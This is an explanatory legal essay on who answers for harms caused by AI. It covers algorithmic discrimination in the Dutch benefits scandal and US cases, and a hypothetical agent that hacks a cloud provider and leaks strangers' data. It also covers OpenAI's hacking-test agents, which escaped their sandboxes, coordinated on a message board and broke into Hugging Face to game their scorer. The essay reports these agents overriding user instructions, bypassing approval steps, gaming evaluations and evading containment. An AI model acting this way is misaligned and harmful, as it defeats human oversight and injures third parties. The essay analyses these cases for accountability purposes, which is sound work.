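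The statistics therefore cannot prove an individual parent's case. The government also objected that the figures may not fully account for the make-up of the group receiving the benefit. That is a fair point, since poorer families received more money and could owe more, but the parents could not investigate it. Even the institute, with the tax authorities' cooperation, waited about five months for the first data and had to analyse them on the authorities' own computers.

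European equality law deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once the statistics create a presumption of discrimination, the tax authorities have to show that they did not discriminate in the particular case. This is fair because they hold the evidence. Earlier, they had put the burden on the parents, who had to prove their innocence without knowing what they were accused of.

In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government acknowledged that the institute had found indirect race discrimination in all six cases published by then, and direct discrimination in none. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their race. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The government still intended to contest the other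 cases one by one. Wynia's Week's *Dit college moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen*, an opinion article hostile to the institute, points out that its rulings are not binding and that it cannot award compensation.

The difference between intent and effect matters even more in the United States. Mobley can rely on the effect of Workday's software, because employment law prohibits practices that disadvantage a racial group without a business need. But an equal protection claim against the police under the Constitution requires proof of intent. A Black man wrongly arrested after a face recognition match would have to show that the police meant to treat him worse because of his race, and error rates alone could not prove that. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules based on effect. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue, but they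 have to gather the evidence and pay for the case themselves.

### Is an algorithm easier to catch than a person?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. A prejudiced recruiter can lie about her reasons or be unaware of them. An auditor of a hiring program can examine the data and the goal its designers chose, then change one detail of an application and run the program again. To detect bias among human recruiters, Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send out about 5,000 fictitious CVs for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They found that CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

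The Dutch figures partly support this view. The widest gap in the table, nearly twice the model's, came from investigations run by people. Removing the algorithm would have left that gap in place. The human decisions were also harder to study because nobody had kept a systematic record of which parents had received the label of intent or gross negligence, so someone had to search civil servants' notes case by case.

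Yet the authorities used the model for years before the regulator exposed the citizenship question, because outsiders could not see how it worked. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their claim depends on laws that make organisations keep records and open them to scrutiny. Without such laws, an algorithm can be as opaque as a recruiter and affect many more people.

Face recognition is also easier to test as a system than to challenge in an individual case. A laboratory can measure an algorithm's false matches by race much more precisely than anyone can measure a detective's prejudice. But Robert Williams learned that software had been involved only because he heard a detective mention the computer. Mobley, by contrast, already suspects the software but needs Workday's records to show what it did. If he gets them, one analysis might reveal a pattern across thousands of employers that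 would have been almost impossible to find in their recruiters' separate decisions.

Detecting discrimination also requires information that privacy law discourages organisations from keeping. The Dutch regulator punished the tax authorities for keeping records of people's second nationalities, while the human rights institute needed data on descent to measure the discrimination. Privacy and detection can be reconciled by giving an independent body access to such data and withholding it from the officials who decide claims. Statistics Netherlands, for example, found that about half of the recognised victims were born abroad, without benefits officers needing to know where any of them came from.

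## A booking agent that leaks strangers' data: one harm under five liability rules

The Dutch tax authorities and the Detroit police chose to act on software output, so their victims knew whom to accuse. An AI agent can act without a human deciding to do so each time, and it can harm people who have never dealt with its makers or users. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through a hypothetical case of this kind.

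Alice uses an agent that Company Y sells as a personal assistant. She keeps her name, phone number and credit card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, and has given the agent a link to it. Whenever she sets the agent a task, she tells it to ask her before it buys anything, opens sensitive data she hasn't authorised or does anything else with serious consequences. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. This keeps Z offline for longer, and the agent accidentally makes other customers' documents public, some of which identity thieves use.

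The agent's written reasoning shows that it regarded the break-in as a serious step and would normally have consulted Alice. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Suppose that one of the strangers is a man called Ben, and that a thief borrows S$8,000 in his name. Six parties are involved in his loss:

- **The model developer** trained the language model that does the agent's reasoning and taught it to operate a computer screen.
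- **The tooling provider** supplied the software that turns the model's choices into clicks and keystrokes.
- **Company Y** built the assistant from these parts and sold it.
- **Alice** gave it the task.
- **Z** stored the documents, which makes it a victim and also a possible defendant.
- **Ben and the other strangers** chose only where to keep their documents.

Most of the lawyers and technologists IMDA consulted thought existing law could deal with many such cases, but they expected victims to have great trouble proving them. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta but no one from a consumer organisation, which may have affected how much weight it gave to victims' trouble with proof.

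### Can the agent answer for itself?

Company Y might argue that the agent, not Y, broke in. Air Canada tried this defence after its chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could pay full price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the tribunal called the claim that the chatbot should answer for itself "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another.

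If courts accepted the airline's argument, victims would have nobody to sue. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats an AI system as property, so neither an agent nor any sub-agent it creates can be a defendant. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that a California statute, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

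Ben still needs more than this. Moffatt was a customer who asked the airline a question and relied on the answer, so it was easy to find that the airline owed him care. Ben has never heard of Y. He needs a rule that makes somebody liable to him, and his prospects vary a good deal between the candidates:

| Rule | Who might pay Ben | What he must prove | What he may not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
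| Negligence | Most likely Y or the model developer | A duty to him, carelessness, causation and a foreseeable kind of harm | Anything, if everyone took reasonable care |
| Vicarious liability | Alice or Y, whichever counts as the agent's employer | That the break-in was part of the agent's job | Anything, if the agent had left its job behind |
| EU product liability | Y and the model developer | A defect, causation and a listed kind of damage | The S$8,000 and his loss of privacy |
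| Strict liability for dangerous things | The agent's "keeper" | That the agent caused the loss and that the rule covers agents | Losses above any cap |
| Contract | At most Z | That Z broke a promise to him | Whatever Z's terms validly exclude |

### Negligence

Ben's first difficulty is showing that the companies owed him a **duty** of care. Singapore's courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough for one to have to consider the other, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The IMDA group agreed that carelessness by the companies could foreseeably harm people like Ben. It doubted that Y was close enough to him, because a duty to Ben would be almost a duty to the whole world. In favour of a duty, companies build these agents for use on a huge scale, and people expect the companies to keep fixing security holes. Carmakers owe a duty to pedestrians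 they have never heard of, so the number of possible victims can't rule out a duty by itself.

But Ben, unlike an injured pedestrian, has lost only money. English and American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. Singapore's courts apply the same test to every kind of loss, so Ben might do better there.

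**Breach** means falling short of reasonable care, and the standard depends on what each party controlled. The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts more reliably, and told Y how often the model failed. The tooling provider's software worked as designed, clicking where the model's output specified. Z had industry-standard security, though courts may come to expect companies like Z to defend against agents specifically.

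Alice did more than most users would. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and such a person surely doesn't have to stay up until midnight to watch the program, since she uses it to avoid staying up that late.

Y looks the most exposed to liability. Alice's request to be consulted was only text in a prompt, which the model could weigh against the risk of missing the class. Y could have built an approval step into the software, though even that might not have been enough. A member of the group described a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval to release the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the requirement. Y would cite this as proof that no safeguard is perfect. Ben would reply that before selling an agent, companies should test whether it can get round its safeguards. He would need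 an expert witness to tell the court what such a test would have found.

**Causation** requires Ben to link the careless act to the leak. The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, especially for Alice, because it suggests that the agent would have overridden a better-worded prompt too. But a model generates this reasoning the same way it generates other text, and it may not accurately describe what led to the action. To separate the model developer's contribution from Y's, Ben might need training data, test results and code that both companies regard as trade secrets. Y could also argue that the thief took the money, but that argument is weak when theft is the obvious result of publishing people's identity documents.

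**A foreseeable kind of harm** is the last requirement, but the way the harm came about need not be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case that IMDA cites, a paraffin lamp fell into an unguarded manhole and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns are a foreseeable result of a paraffin lamp accident, so the boy won. Similarly, a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts could have foreseen financial losses, even if it expected them to come from bad trades.

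Ben's case may therefore depend on how the judge describes what happened to him. Financial loss was foreseeable from an agent with access to a credit card, but identity theft after a data breach at another company is less foreseeable when the product books restaurants. Some members of the group argued that even unexpected harms count as foreseen, because everyone knows agents behave unpredictably. Taken literally, that would make every harm foreseeable. Yao accepts that foreseeability at this general level can help establish a duty, but points out that it doesn't determine how a court should divide fault between several defendants.

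In July 2026, two months after the paper came out, OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, as Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes. This makes the defence harder, because a developer who releases an agent now can hardly claim that nobody imagined one breaking into a server. Even so, Ben would recover nothing in negligence if all the companies had taken every reasonable precaution.

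### Is an agent like an employee?

Under vicarious liability, employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *Agentic AI Part II*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, expects the related law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, to be one of the most important frameworks for AI agents in the United States. Most of agency law is about when an agent's deals bind the person it acts for. That doesn't help Ben, because nobody made a deal with him, so vicarious liability is more promising.

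Strictly speaking, an employer's liability for its employees does not extend to AI systems, because the employee must have committed a wrong and an AI system has no legal duties to breach. But a court or a legislature could extend the rule by analogy. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that attributing an agent's acts to people in this way has the same practical effect as making AI a legal person, without granting it moral standing.

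Under this analogy, liability depends on whether the agent was still doing its job. An employer is liable when a delivery driver speeds to arrive on time (a detour), but not when he leaves his route to burgle a house (a frolic). Yao applies this distinction to agents that change their intermediate goals without checking with the user, and would use the logs to find when the agent departed from its authorised task. Alice's agent did so when it decided not to consult her. Responsibility from then on would tend to shift from the user to the maker, under strict product liability.

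The ordinary test for employees seems to give the opposite result. An American court would ask whether the employee had begun a course of conduct that wasn't meant to serve the employer at all. Alice's agent had no purposes of its own in the story, and it hacked Z to book her class. That looks like a detour, and on that reading Alice owes Ben S$8,000 even though she had told the agent to ask first.

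One way to avoid this harsh result is to treat Y as the employer. An agency that supplies temporary staff also lets its clients set the tasks, but it selects and trains the staff. Alice chooses the agent's tasks, but Y largely determines how the agent carries them out and can change its behaviour overnight with an update. If someone has to answer for the agent as an employer would, Y is the better candidate because it has much more of the relevant control.

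Roman law offers a compromise. Mukherjee and Chang describe how a master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. If the slave acted on the master's direct orders, the master was liable for the full amount. Otherwise, the master's liability for deals connected with the fund stopped at its value. A similar rule could cap Alice's liability at the payment limit she had put on her card. However, the Roman rule concerned business transactions, and under such a cap Ben would have to find someone else to pay the rest.

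### Defective products: the new European directive

Product liability would let Ben sue Y without proving that it was careless. Singapore's version covers only narrow categories of goods and does not extend to losses from AI. The European Union has just rewritten its own. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe how Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. If the leak had happened in the EU under the new rules, Ben's claim would go as follows:

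1. He shows that the agent is a product. The directive covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. (It excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.) Y is the manufacturer, and the model developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component.
2. He asks for evidence. Once he has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order Y to disclose what it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require Y to present it in a form that he can understand.
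3. He shows a defect, meaning that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court presumes one if Y withholds the evidence, if the agent breached mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. He shows causation. The court presumes it if the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
5. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. Y may then try to rebut the presumption.
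6. He shows that his damage is of a kind the directive covers.

These presumptions would remove most of Ben's problems with negligence, but his claim would still fail because the directive doesn't cover his kind of harm. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Ben could claim the cost of recovering his family photographs if the agent had deleted them, but he gets nothing for the publication of his identity documents unless the experience makes him ill. Z cannot claim either, since only natural persons can.

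Ben would do better under EU data protection law, which allows compensation for both financial loss and distress. But his claim would mainly be against whoever was responsible for handling his data, probably Z, which would have a good defense if its security was adequate.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products marketed after 8 December, which the EU corrected from 9 December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve more countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. A directive generally cannot be enforced against a private company until a national law implements it, so a victim in Hungary may be able to use the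 new presumptions months before one in Portugal.

Countries will also differ over a defence that is important for AI. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep excluding this defence and that Germany will generally keep it. Even in Germany, Y would have some difficulty using the defence. The particular break-in may have been impossible to predict, but Y could have tested for the agent's tendency to override its user's instructions.

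The European Commission's second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, fitted Ben's loss much better. It covered claims based on fault, including those for financial loss and breaches of privacy. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, courts could presume that the breach had caused the output. Ben would still have had to prove the breach, with little help getting evidence. The proposal's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and an assistant that books classes is probably not one.

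The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. It said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between the governments and the European Parliament. Opponents had argued that the proposal duplicated the AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was by then trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Ben's case shows that the proposal only partly overlapped with the product rules.

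US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous systems. Its definition of harm appears to include financial injury, which would make it more useful to Ben than the European directive. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. American victims now depend mostly on state law, much of which developed around physical goods.

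### Dangerous animals and burst reservoirs

Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger, or any other animal of a dangerous species, is strictly liable for the damage it does, however strong the cage was. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a similar law for a user who releases an AI agent and loses control of it. Ben would then have to prove only who the agent's keeper was and that the agent caused his loss.

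The article also identifies the main difficulty, which is that a user may have no reason to think her agent is dangerous if agents misbehave rarely and at random, whereas everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. For animals such as dogs, which don't belong to a dangerous species, the 1971 Act generally requires the keeper to have known about the characteristic that made the animal dangerous. Alice had no such knowledge, but Y and the model developer can study the behaviour of thousands of copies and may well have seen some override their instructions. This is a reason to treat the companies, rather than their customers, as the keepers.

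An older rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. A landowner who brings something dangerous onto his land is liable if it escapes and does damage, even if he was not negligent. Some members of the IMDA group found the comparison useful, while others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous. As it stands, the rule protects neighbouring land, so Ben could not use it.

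A legislature could write a new rule. In one version that the group discussed, the model developer, the system provider and the deployer would share strict liability. Ben could claim from any of them, and they would then settle their shares among themselves. Or the law could name one company that must pay Ben first and could then recover the money from the others. Under either rule, Ben would not have to argue about whether the fault lay in the training, the design or the prompt.

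Some members of the group feared that liability without fault would be unlimited and might keep firms out of the market altogether. A reservoir can flood only what lies below it, but an agent can do damage almost anywhere on the internet. The group considered capping damages or limiting the number of "hops" between the agent and the victim. A one-hop limit would presumably compensate Z, whose servers the agent attacked, and exclude Ben, whose loss came through Z.

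Strict liability would still seem to give companies a reason to test their agents, because a company that tests well should have fewer accidents and pay less in damages. The Business Times repeats the objection that strict liability would remove this incentive by treating careful and careless companies alike. But the incentive weakens mainly when insurers ignore a company's record or the harm is larger than the company can pay for. The group's related worry about users is more convincing, because if Y always pays, Alice has less reason to be careful about what her agent can open.

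### What the terms of use do

Ben has no contract with Y, and generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. He does have a contract with Z, and may have a claim if Z promised a level of security that it failed to provide. But Z met the industry standard, and its terms may limit what it owes.

Contracts matter much more to Alice. Y's terms state that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" and that users remain responsible for what it does. Suppose Ben successfully sues her for S$8,000 and she tries to recover it from Y. Companies often limit their liability to customers. OpenAI's American consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If Y has a similar term and Alice pays S$20 a month, she can recover at most S$240 and must bear the remaining S$7,760 herself.

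Y has probably accepted similar terms from the model developer. Each company can pass the risk on to a customer with less bargaining power, until the risk reaches someone who has no customers. The IMDA group worried about this and asked whether disclaimers should have to stop at some point. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already restricts certain exclusions of liability, and under the EU directive a manufacturer cannot contract out of its liability to an injured person.

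A disclaimer can also affect negligence claims, because a warning may count as a reasonable precaution or limit the scope of the duty. This makes some sense between Y and Alice, since she could have read the terms. But it would be very odd if a notice on a website Ben never visited reduced what Y owed him.

Between businesses, contracts can work well. A company whose agents buy supplies could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, and have an employee check the orders every Friday. Without such a term, an agent can commit its user to an expensive deal. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly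 4,000 euros to attend.

Whether Heyneman was legally bound is uncertain. The closest case in Singapore is *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a technical failure led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority upheld the trades because the programmer of the winning side's software hadn't known of any mistake when he wrote it. The dissenting judge asked instead whether a reasonable trader would have seen the price as an obvious error. The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but in Heyneman's case no programmer had any view about sponsoring an event in Davos. The dissenting approach would have protected him only if the price looked like an obvious mistake to the organisers, and 24,000 francs may be an ordinary price in Davos.

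### Pomeranians, wolves and copies

All these rules require Ben to find someone to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard have developed a "canine" framework that classifies agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible party who can control them. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) gives an example of each type:

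| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a programmer |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: military AI | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Owners of Pomeranians and pit bulls pay for the harm their animals do, and pit bulls also need stricter regulation. According to Harvard Magazine, society would largely tolerate foxes, though someone who deliberately released a malicious model could still be liable. The law would keep wolves away from anything important, and an industry insurance pool or government fund could compensate their victims.

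Alice's agent is hard to classify because Y sold it as a harmless Pomeranian, and it behaved like one until midnight. A buyer can see that a dog is a pit bull, but Alice could not see that her assistant could hack a cloud provider. Domestication also combines having an identifiable owner with being under that owner's control. Ben could probably identify Alice as the user, but she had almost no control over what the agent did. Finding an owner helps Ben get compensation, while preventing the next leak depends on whoever has control.

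Weinstock proposes that agents carry digital "collars" that identify their owners and state what the agents may do. A bank's website could turn away an agent without a collar, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. A collar would not have kept Alice's agent out of Z's servers, since hacking bypasses entry checks. It might have helped investigators afterwards if the agent had needed one to run.

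Even then, they might not know which agent had done it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who lets an agent improve his internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's models and send out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other systems say they stayed within his instructions, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

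Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity links each action to a human who may have to answer for it. Ben needs this kind first. Without it, if Alice's assistant had passed the task of fetching her document to another company's agent, he might sue Y for what that agent did. Thick identity separates AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They compare an AI economy without thick identity to a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for a murderous employee but could do nothing to the employee.

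The article's solution to both problems is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own and AI agents run. It could own property and be sued, and it would act through a secure digital certificate. An agent that needed money and computing power for its goals would have a reason to avoid paying damages and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. In the long run, the article argues, badly organised A-corps would run out of resources, and the survivors would respond to legal penalties much as companies do now.

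That prediction assumes that agents will plan ahead and value their A-corp's assets above a quick success, but the agent in Alice's story risked a great deal for a place in a class. Owners also might not leave enough money in an A-corp to pay its victims. The certificate is better suited to contracts than to break-ins, because an agent would have to present it to buy something but would not present it when hacking. The best clue in Z's logs might be that the intruder had opened Alice's document, unless providers of computing power required a certificate before running any agent and recorded what each one did.

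## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach: testing the law on a real case

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well the agents could hack. OpenAI trained the agents, ran them and chose the test, so a victim would not have to divide the fault among a model developer, an app company and a user, as Ben had to. If applying the law is difficult even in this simpler case, it will be more difficult with Alice's assistant.

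### What OpenAI knew, and when

The timeline comes from a technical report by OpenAI and its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both dated 26 August. The agents were supposed to work separately in sealed test environments. This containment failed more than once, and people at OpenAI saw parts of the failure weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
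|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and left each other notes on an improvised message board | An internal team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the break-in, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July; the leaders of the response did not grasp the importance of the message board |
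| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents; a day later it connected them to the breach and told Hugging Face |

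OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents. The two companies made the connection by comparing what each had found. The stolen credentials in the agents' files included some that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

The best independent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, or about ten a minute. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

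Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat. Many had impossible tasks, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. It didn't, so the attack could not have raised their scores, and nobody gained from it.

METR looked mainly at the agents. OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which would matter most to a court, therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

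OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the breach, but OpenAI and other AI firms have often revealed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. National Law Review lists an Australian government website that contained health information among the other targets of OpenAI's agents. A government that learns of such an intrusion late is also late to warn patients, secure the site and demand an explanation. In September, OpenAI published a policy of leaning towards disclosure even when it is unsure whether an incident matters.

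### Carelessness after a warning

A civil claim against an AI company over a breach like this would most likely rest on negligence, according to a legal explainer in the Cyprus Mail. The company would probably answer that it had taken reasonable measures and could not have foreseen what the agents did.

OpenAI has called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". Each further incident weakens that defence, but a court asks what a company should have foreseen when it acted, so the order of events matters. In May 2026, somebody attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI didn't know of the link in July and had no reason to suspect it, the attack shows little about what OpenAI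 should have foreseen then. But the attack would count heavily against a company that ran a similar test in November.

OpenAI's own records are better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour behind the breach to more than two months before it. By 5 July, staff knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over a service they were only supposed to use. The tests resumed two days later. It would be hard to argue that nobody at that point could have imagined the agents breaking into another organisation's computers.

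OpenAI might reply that the people who handled the July failure did not understand what another team had seen in May. This is the problem of many hands inside one company. It may excuse the individuals, but American courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to their employer. If so, it also suggests that OpenAI was careless in a separate way, because a company that tests hacking agents needs a way for a team that sees one on the internet to alert the people who could stop the test.

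The harder part of the claim is saying what OpenAI should have done differently. It deliberately turned off some safeguards because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that block an agent, but a much weaker reason to go without those that raise an alarm, which need not affect the result. OpenAI's report concludes that the safeguards in its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

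Such monitoring would have to be largely automatic, since no person can read ten messages a minute for five days. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents now work too fast and in too great a volume for humans to supervise in detail. A plaintiff could also criticise the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, then gave it problems that might have no solution.

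*Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) observes that AI executives have recently said even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm third parties. These statements help plaintiffs prove that the harm was foreseeable, but they also help the companies, because it is not negligent to fail to do the impossible. A plaintiff's best answer is that if no safeguard works reliably, reasonable care may require a company to test its agents on machines with no connection to anything else, or to postpone the test.

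Hugging Face may never make any of these arguments, because its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. Customers whose data leaked in a breach could sue, and so could shareholders if the hacked company's value fell. Both groups might also sue the hacked company, whose security holes let the agents in. Other cases may have more defendants. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test and said that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had accidentally given the model internet access. California's AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI itself, but it lets the developer argue that someone else shares the responsibility.

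### A break-in that nobody intended

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets a victim sue if the loss is at least $5,000, and the loss from an intrusion on this scale would almost certainly exceed that.

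Criminal law generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains. American law commonly distinguishes four such states. They differ in what an OpenAI manager would have to have been thinking when the tests resumed on 7 July:

| State of mind | What it means | What the manager would have thought |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Aiming at the result | The agents should break into another company |
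| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | The agents will break into another company |
| Recklessness | Being aware of a serious risk and taking it without good reason | They may well do it, but the results are due on Friday |
| Negligence | Being unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nothing about other companies at all |

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests intention or knowledge. The people who responded to the alerts seem to have been negligent at worst, or reckless if any of them realised that outsiders were in danger. Neither is enough for liability under the CFAA. Even the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage requires the defendant to have entered the computer intentionally.

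The closest thing to a guilty mind in this case appears in the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against its goal of finding a solution. If an employee had written this in a diary, prosecutors could have used it as strong evidence against her and, in some circumstances, against her employer. But an agent is not a person who can commit a crime, so there is no guilty employee whose intent a court could attribute to OpenAI.

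Dickinson Wright points to a way round this. A leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On that view, a company cannot claim that its agent acted independently, because the agent is only a tool. The firm is right that this hurts companies, but it only makes them responsible for what the agent did, and the CFAA also requires intent. If a man leaves his lawnmower running and it rolls into his neighbour's garden, he is responsible for the damage, but treating the mower as his instrument doesn't show that he intended to enter the garden.

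No court has decided how to establish intent when an AI system, rather than a human, causes an intrusion. The closest recent decision concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose agents covertly accessed the private accounts of Amazon customers. On 5 August, a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that this access violated the CFAA.

That ruling settles little about the July breach, though AI companies may cite it. It concerned Amazon's likelihood of success, a preliminary question. More importantly, Perplexity's agents were acting for human users. A customer who sends an agent into her own account wants it to go there, so a court can look for intent in a person, as it usually does. She can also argue that she gave the agent permission. The agents at Hugging Face used credentials they had found exposed online, and no account holder had asked them to do anything.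 The lack of permission is much clearer than in Amazon's case, but the human intent is missing.

### Three suits without Hugging Face

Hugging Face isn't suing, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking statute and the state's Unfair Competition Law. It argues that developers cannot avoid the consequences of unsafe conduct "just by claiming that ‘an AI did it’", and that agents will keep hacking until a court intervenes.

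LASST has two problems. State hacking laws, like the federal one, generally require intentional or knowing conduct. And California's statute gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, so LASST may have to explain what it lost before a judge considers whether OpenAI did anything wrong. OpenAI responds that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. These are real corrections, but OpenAI made them after the breach, so they don't show that it was careful beforehand.

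Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the breach. The complaint runs to over 80 pages and is mainly about the safety of ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). After the breach, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, citing Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian website. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. Most of his other requests, such as a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, concern that product and would not have affected the Hugging Face breach.

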